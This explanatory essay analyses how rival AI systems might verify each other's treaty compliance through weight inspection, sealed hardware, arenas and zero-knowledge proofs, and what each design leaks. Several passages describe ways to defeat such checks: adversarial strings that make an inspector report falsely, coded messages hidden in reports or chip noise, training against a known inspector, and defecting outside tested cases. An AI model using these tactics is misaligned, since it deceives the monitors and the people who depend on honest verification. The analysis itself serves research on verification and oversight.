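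Better tools make a deal harder only if they improve spying faster than they improve the detection of cheating. In the numerical example, if new tools double the chance that each visit detects cheating but quadruple what the visit adds to A's result from attacking, then enough access to make detection certain adds 25 to that result instead of 12.5, and the deal becomes impossible. If both only doubled, the range of acceptable deals would stay the same, and A would need half as much access.

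Others are more optimistic. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) expects new tools to let states and companies prove compliance without exposing their secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on AI development could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties was. But like Daley, it deals mainly with checks on computing hardware, which reveal far less about an AI than its weights do.

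Daley's warning about stored data applies especially strongly to weights, because a rival that keeps the file can examine it again whenever its tools improve. For example, a rival that obtained weights in 2025 could apply the method for turning a model's activations into written descriptions, which researchers published in 2026. To judge what it is giving away, an AI therefore has to guess how well anyone will be able to read a network for as long as its secrets matter.

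### How weights differ from a military base

A state that regrets admitting inspectors can expel them, which in Coe and Vaynman's model removes any advantage the other side gained from the access. This is roughly true of a military base, because the commander can make what the inspectors learned outdated by moving the guards. An AI that regrets showing its weights can't remove its rival's advantage this way, because the rival still knows the weights.

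In the numerical example, suppose that inspections certain to detect cheating would add 12.5 to A's result from attacking, and that B accepts inspections with a 70% chance of detecting it. A's result from attacking would then rise by 8.75, from 45 to 53.75. If a war still destroyed 20, B's result would fall from 35 to 26.25. A state could return to 35 by ending the inspections, but an AI that had shown its weights would stay at 26.25 until it had changed enough to make its rival's copy useless for planning an attack. In any later dispute, the rival could press it to accept little more than 26.25.

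Weights also hold more secrets in one place than reactors do. International inspectors can check a country's reactors without learning much about its army, and Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why so many states accept nuclear inspections. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they raised no wider military concerns. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they weren't building a bomb. An AI's weights may mix together its abilities, its weaknesses and its willingness to keep a promise, which in Vaynman and Volpe's terms makes them look more like cyber weapons than reactors.

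Arms inspectors leave the weapons where they found them. American inspectors at the exit of a Soviet factory measured missiles but couldn't take one home, whereas a rival that receives an AI's weights can use the copy. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the means to produce it. This criticism applies mainly to treaties that limit AI development, but it also suggests that the cost of showing weights is higher than the record of arms inspections indicates, because that record includes no comparable loss from copying.

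The comparison with arms control may also fail when one side is far ahead. Daley notes that some nuclear treaties depended partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. If the leader in AI could gain a lasting advantage over everyone else, it would have little reason to accept monitoring. When both states can arm in Coe and Vaynman's model, no deal is possible if the trade-off is too severe for either, so the side with more to lose can block an agreement that would suit the other.

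Software has an advantage over a fortress because its owner can change it much faster. Britain would have needed years to replenish its stocks, while an AI might retrain within weeks. But fast changes also make cheating easier. The naval treaties worked without inspections because nobody could build a battleship overnight. An AI could show its real weights in the morning and be running different ones by the afternoon. To rule that out, its rival would have to keep checking which weights it was running.

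## Designs that let a rival check without keeping what it sees

In the exchanges considered so far, each side gets a file that it can run and study for years. A rival that only wants to know whether an AI would honour a treaty doesn't need the file, and several designs try to give it just the answer. In a sealed inspection, the other side receives only an agreed verdict.

In the earlier war example, proof of strength also exposed a weak point, so a strong side 2 gained from disclosure only if it received more than three quarters of what peace saves. With a sealed verdict, it would gain from any share above zero.

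### Copies that inspect each other in isolation

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI put a copy of itself on a shared, secure machine with no outside connection. The copies would read and test each other until each knew what the other wanted and which commitments bound it. Each copy would then send its owner only what the two sides need for the bargain, such as whether the other AI would keep the treaty, and the two sides would wipe the machine.

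If the isolation holds, neither owner ever has the other's weights, so neither can use the other's abilities, rehearse threats on a private copy, or spend the next year searching for adversarial inputs. Plans and bargaining limits also stay hidden, except for what the verdict reveals. In theory, the design removes almost all of the five costs.

However, the copies still share their owners' goals. A copy that has found the other AI's weak point has a strong reason to smuggle the information out. Each copy can also attack the other inside the box. An AI that meant to break the treaty could use gradients to find a string that makes the inspecting copy report that nothing is wrong. In the prompt injection experiment, attackers with the weights got past a strong defence more than half the time.

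Two one-way inspections would be safer than a single mutual inspection. In each, the inspector could run the other AI's file, but the other AI couldn't read the inspector's. A treacherous AI could still plant an attack in its own file beforehand, though it would have to design it without seeing the target.

If one of the rivals owns the machine that runs the check, it may be able to read the other's weights directly from the machine's memory.

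### Simple negotiators in a neutral arena

Hotz refused to hand over his source code because of the security risk. One reply is that the risk is real but avoidable.

Two AIs could cooperate through readable code by each writing a program to negotiate on its behalf. The programs must be able to reason about each other, but they could be much simpler than the AIs. A neutral computing environment, called an arena, would run both programs, let them read each other's code and publish only the outcome, for example that A gets 55% of a disputed resource and B gets 45%. Neither AI would receive the other's program or weights.

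Each AI would want its negotiator to be easy to reason about, because a program like DupocBot cooperates only when it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Each would also want its negotiator to pursue its real aims, or it would end up with a deal it didn't want. The AI itself can remain opaque. Even humans could use the arena, although nobody can read their source code.

Critics object that two superintelligent AIs dividing up the world would have no court to enforce the verdict. Each could send a negotiator that doesn't know its owner's true goals and is built to extract the largest possible concessions. The owner would then take the concessions and break the deal. The other side couldn't discover this plan by reading the negotiator, because the negotiator would be sincere.

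Defenders of the arena answer that any agreement fails if nobody expects the parties to respect it, however they negotiated it. Once that expectation exists, the security risk of showing code and the incentive to lie about it are no longer obstacles. Defenders add that reliable deals benefit everyone, so capable AIs would have good reason to work out which verdicts others will respect.

The reply meets Hotz's security objection, since no weights change hands and the five costs can arise only through the verdict. But an AI would show its weights partly to convince a rival that it would keep its word, and the arena doesn't help with that. The rival would still have to inspect the AI, or the AI would have to give the negotiator control over whatever the deal covers.

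A program could hold the keys to a payment or a data centre and release them once both sides had done what they agreed to. The sides could also trade in stages. If A hands over something worth 100 in 20 equal instalments, and B pays for each before the next arrives, neither can gain more than 5 by cheating. But it's harder to see how a program could hold an AI's ability to launch a surprise attack.

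### Secure hardware and an inspector that forgets

An inventor selling an idea has a problem similar to that of an AI with a weak point. The buyer won't pay without understanding the idea, and once he understands it he doesn't need to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, an English clockmaker who showed officials his marine chronometer and then waited forty years for the reward.

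In one proposal, an inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents secret even from the machine's owner. The inventor's agent explains the invention and the two agents bargain. If both accept, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together. If either withdraws, the hardware deletes the whole session, including the agent that saw the invention. Suppose the invention is worth 1 with investment and 0.4 without. If the agents split the gain equally, the inventor gets 0.7 and the investor gets 0.3. Without the secure hardware, the inventor doesn't disclose the invention and gets 0.4, while the investor gets 0.

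Two rival AIs would need a different ending, because neither wants the other to keep a copy of its weights, even if they reach an agreement. Their inspection might run as follows.

1. The AIs agree on an inspector, a question and the possible answers.
2. The hardware loads the inspector and signs a certificate identifying its code, which both sides check.
3. The AI under inspection sends its weights, encrypted so that only that hardware can read them.
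4. The inspector studies the weights and outputs "pass" or "fail".
5. The hardware erases both the weights and the inspector.

A human inspector can't forget where the guards stood, so the inspected state has to rely on a promise that nobody will use the knowledge. An AI inspector can be erased after the inspection, which makes that promise unnecessary. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem required a binding commitment not to attack the weak point, but here the rival never learns where the weak point is. If the hardware works, showing the weights no longer exposes the AI to copying, adversarial inputs or manipulation.

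To guard against faulty or dishonest hardware, Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that at least *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. If each colluder independently has a probability *p* of exposing the theft, the group escapes with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A secret worth *ω* brings each of them *ω*/*k* if they escape and costs each a penalty *C* if they don't. Stealing doesn't pay as long as

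*ω* ≤ *kC* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) / (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.5 and a penalty of $10 million, a single provider can be trusted with a secret worth up to $10 million, and a group of three with a secret worth up to $210 million. The second figure is more than the $140 million estimated earlier for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But the formula assumes that someone can punish the providers and that they care more about the penalty than about who wins. No fine would match the value of weights that could decide a war, and one of the rivals might control a provider. An inventor whose secret is worth too much can reveal only part of it, but an inspector would learn very little from part of a neural network.

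Secure hardware has a mixed recent record. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), by a co-author of the NDAI paper, reviews several failures at companies that use such hardware to keep customers' prompts private. A breached server at Phala was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the hardware worked, but software inside it accepted administrative commands without a password. For two days in November, an attacker used a second flaw to reach that software and run malicious code.

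Volunteer auditors had noticed the missing password in August but did not find the rest of the route. At a third company, Venice, four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a flaw that could let an insider read the answers customers received. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these companies share.

None of these failures involved breaking the chip's own protection, so careful engineering might have prevented them. Two AIs would presumably examine the software much more thoroughly than a handful of volunteers. But they would also face a far more capable attacker with more to gain, and a single break-in would let that attacker keep the weights permanently.

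An AI might also doubt that a distant machine has the right chip. The AI could test this by writing a program that takes 10 seconds on the real chip and at least 20 on the fastest known imitation. If the correct answer comes back after 10.5 seconds, the chip is probably real, unless the rival has a faster imitation or tampered with the chip at the factory.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a sealed auditing environment that doesn't need chips both sides trust. It relies on repeating computations, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the equipment. If a chip from each side produces the same verdict, neither side can have falsified it alone. To keep the weights secret, the environment must also control what information can leave, because every chip that repeats the computation needs access to the weights.

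### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Alice wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. He learns nothing else from her answers, because he already knew whether he had swapped the balls.

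An AI can use the same idea without trusting any chip. It first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to one set of weights without revealing them. It can then attach to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that does this, and suggested that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

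Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and is apparently the largest model for which anyone has produced proofs of inference. Pogorelec (2026) reports the costs in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
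| Producing proofs on one H100 chip | About 110 tokens a second |
| Storing the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof on an ordinary processor | About 17 seconds |
| Extra computation | 72 to 94 times normal use, per chip |

FlashProve takes about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens of a model's output. The only earlier system to do this for the same model took 14.3 hours, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. At FlashProve's speed, one chip could prove an AI's replies to 10,000 test situations of 1,024 tokens each in about 26 hours, which is very little computing for two AIs trying to avoid a war.

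If an AI proves facts about its weights without handing them over, the rival can't copy them, calculate gradients or rehearse against them in private. The rival gets proven answers to the questions the AI agrees to answer. Proofs would also help if the AI might switch to different weights after the check, because it could attach a proof to every later message showing that the same weights produced it. The AI could still act through a second system that it never declared.

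FlashProve proves which weights produced a reply, but a rival wants to know whether those weights would keep a treaty. Proven replies to test questions don't settle this, because a program can cooperate on the tests and defect elsewhere, as Duclaux and colleagues showed. A probe is also a computation on the model, so in principle an AI could prove that a probe for treachery stayed negative in every test without revealing any activations.

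The rival would still have to choose the right probe in advance. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline. He expects a forklift but gets an elephant. An inspector in a sealed box could have seen that it was an elephant. Secure hardware therefore allows a more open-ended search than proofs do, but unlike proofs, it requires trust in the hardware.

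Some claims also depend on facts that no computation contains. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a company that wants to show a partner that a new drug works. The partner needs a sample to test the drug, but a sample would reveal its structure, which is the trade secret. The claim that an AI's forces would stand down when ordered may be another such claim.

Current proofs also have practical gaps. Anthropic's team doesn't promise that the FlashProve paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while companies run models with rounded decimals. The two versions can diverge on long texts, and when they do, an honest owner can't produce a proof. Each failure reveals a little about the model's hidden activations, so a rival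 could learn something from the pattern of failures after enough requests.

Song proposes proving random samples of the computation that actually took place. By default, this method allows almost half of the computation, or almost half of the words, to be wrong. That may satisfy a customer who suspects a company of substituting a cheaper model, but a rival may worry about one treacherous order in a million words. Reducing the tolerance to 10% would still miss that order, and would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, which takes about 6.6 times as much work.

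Proofs that take less computation can also reveal more of the model. An earlier zero-knowledge method took 388 seconds to prove the output of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds, but each proof contains some of the model's real activations and weights. A rival that asked for enough proofs would gradually collect the network's weights.

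### How ten verdicts add up

Every design reveals at least a verdict. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced the information leaked in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but doesn't think it shows that a whole treaty could withstand a hostile state. Daley also wants designers to test what inspectors could learn by asking repeated questions.

Repetition matters because *n* yes-or-no verdicts can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities, so ten can distinguish 1,024. Suppose a rival wants to find an AI's bargaining limit, which is 40% of a disputed resource. It asks the inspector a reasonable question, whether the AI would keep a treaty that gave it 50%. The answer is yes, so the limit is at most 50%. The rival then asks about 25% (no), 37.5% (no), and 43.75% (yes). After these four verdicts, it knows the limit is between 37.5% and 43.75%. After ten, it knows the limit to within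 a tenth of a percentage point.

Secrets vary enormously in how many such answers they would take to transmit.

| Secret | Yes-or-no answers needed |
|---|---|
| Which of eight data centres the AI would protect first | 3 |
| Its bargaining limit, to within 0.1 percentage points | 10 |
| An adversarial input of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 333 |
| The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model, at 8 bits each | 3.2 trillion |

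Limiting an inspection to a few hundred verdicts therefore rules out copying completely, but does little to protect plans and bargaining limits.

A verdict reveals less when the rival can predict it. If the rival is already 99% sure that the AI will pass, the result reveals only about 0.08 bits on average, and finding a ten-bit secret would take at least 124 such verdicts. But a predictable result doesn't build much trust. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) proves a minimum for how much a useful test reveals. If honest and dishonest parties are equally likely, and a test passes every honest one and only 5.8% of dishonest ones, each decision must reveal at least 0.81 bits.

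The two sides could agree on a leakage budget. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a program that uses private information to help write an answer. At each step, it measures how much that information shifts the probabilities of the next word and subtracts the shift from a fixed budget. As the budget runs down, the private information has less influence. With a budget of 4 units, an observer has at most a 34% chance of guessing a secret six-digit code, which contains 13.8 units of information. The budget covers only one answer, so a treaty would also have to limit how many answers the rival could request.

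### Coded messages from the inspector

An inspector that works for the rival may try to send more than its verdict. Suppose it has found a 20-token adversarial input and may write a report of a few pages. If the report contains 333 places where two words would do equally well, the inspector's choices can encode the whole input. The report would still be accurate, and it would look ordinary to the owner of the inspected AI.

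*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a similar possibility in debates between AIs. When several arguments are equally likely to win, a debater can pick the ones that reveal something the judge never asked about. Checking for lies won't detect this, because every argument can be honest.

Limiting the report to "pass" or "fail" removes most of the inspector's freedom to send out information. The inspector could still fail an AI it believed to be honest, as a signal, or hide information in the tiny numerical variations that AI chips produce when they repeat a calculation. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), statistical checks can limit how much an adversary sends through these variations but can't stop it entirely. The paper's method lets the calculation be repeated exactly, so any difference shows that someone has interfered.

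*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that can't release a user's data until it has recorded the contents and the recipient in a log on separate secure hardware. An inspected AI could use such a log to see exactly what had left the system, which is close to what Daley asks for. However, the AI might not recognise a coded message in the log.

To rule out coded messages, the AI under inspection needs to study the inspector before releasing its weights, but it could then train itself to pass. To prevent this, the AI could publish a fingerprint of its weights before the rival reveals the inspector. The AI could still refuse a suspicious inspector, but it couldn't change its weights to pass. The rival would need a new inspector next time, because the AI could have trained against the old one.

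### What a sealed verdict still changes

A sealed inspection can hide a weak point, but it still reveals the answer to the question it was meant to settle. In the war example, a weak side 2 got 0.6 because side 1 overestimated it. It would lose that advantage as soon as the verdict came out. Side 1 might have promised beforehand to concede more, but after the verdict it would gain by breaking that promise. Erasing the inspector doesn't help, because side 1 needs only the verdict to know that it can concede less.

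A weak AI may be unable to refuse inspection, because unravelling can start once a strong AI can prove its strength safely and gain by doing so. Better designs could therefore leave weak AIs worse off than crude ones did.

A wrong verdict could also start the war that the inspection was supposed to prevent. In the earlier case, the rival thinks there is a 20% chance the AI is treacherous, and its inspector detects treachery 58% of the time. If the inspector also fails 5% of honest AIs, a rival that struck first because of a failed inspection would have about a one-in-four chance of attacking an AI that meant to keep the treaty. The accused AI couldn't show that the inspector was mistaken, because the hardware would already have erased the evidence.
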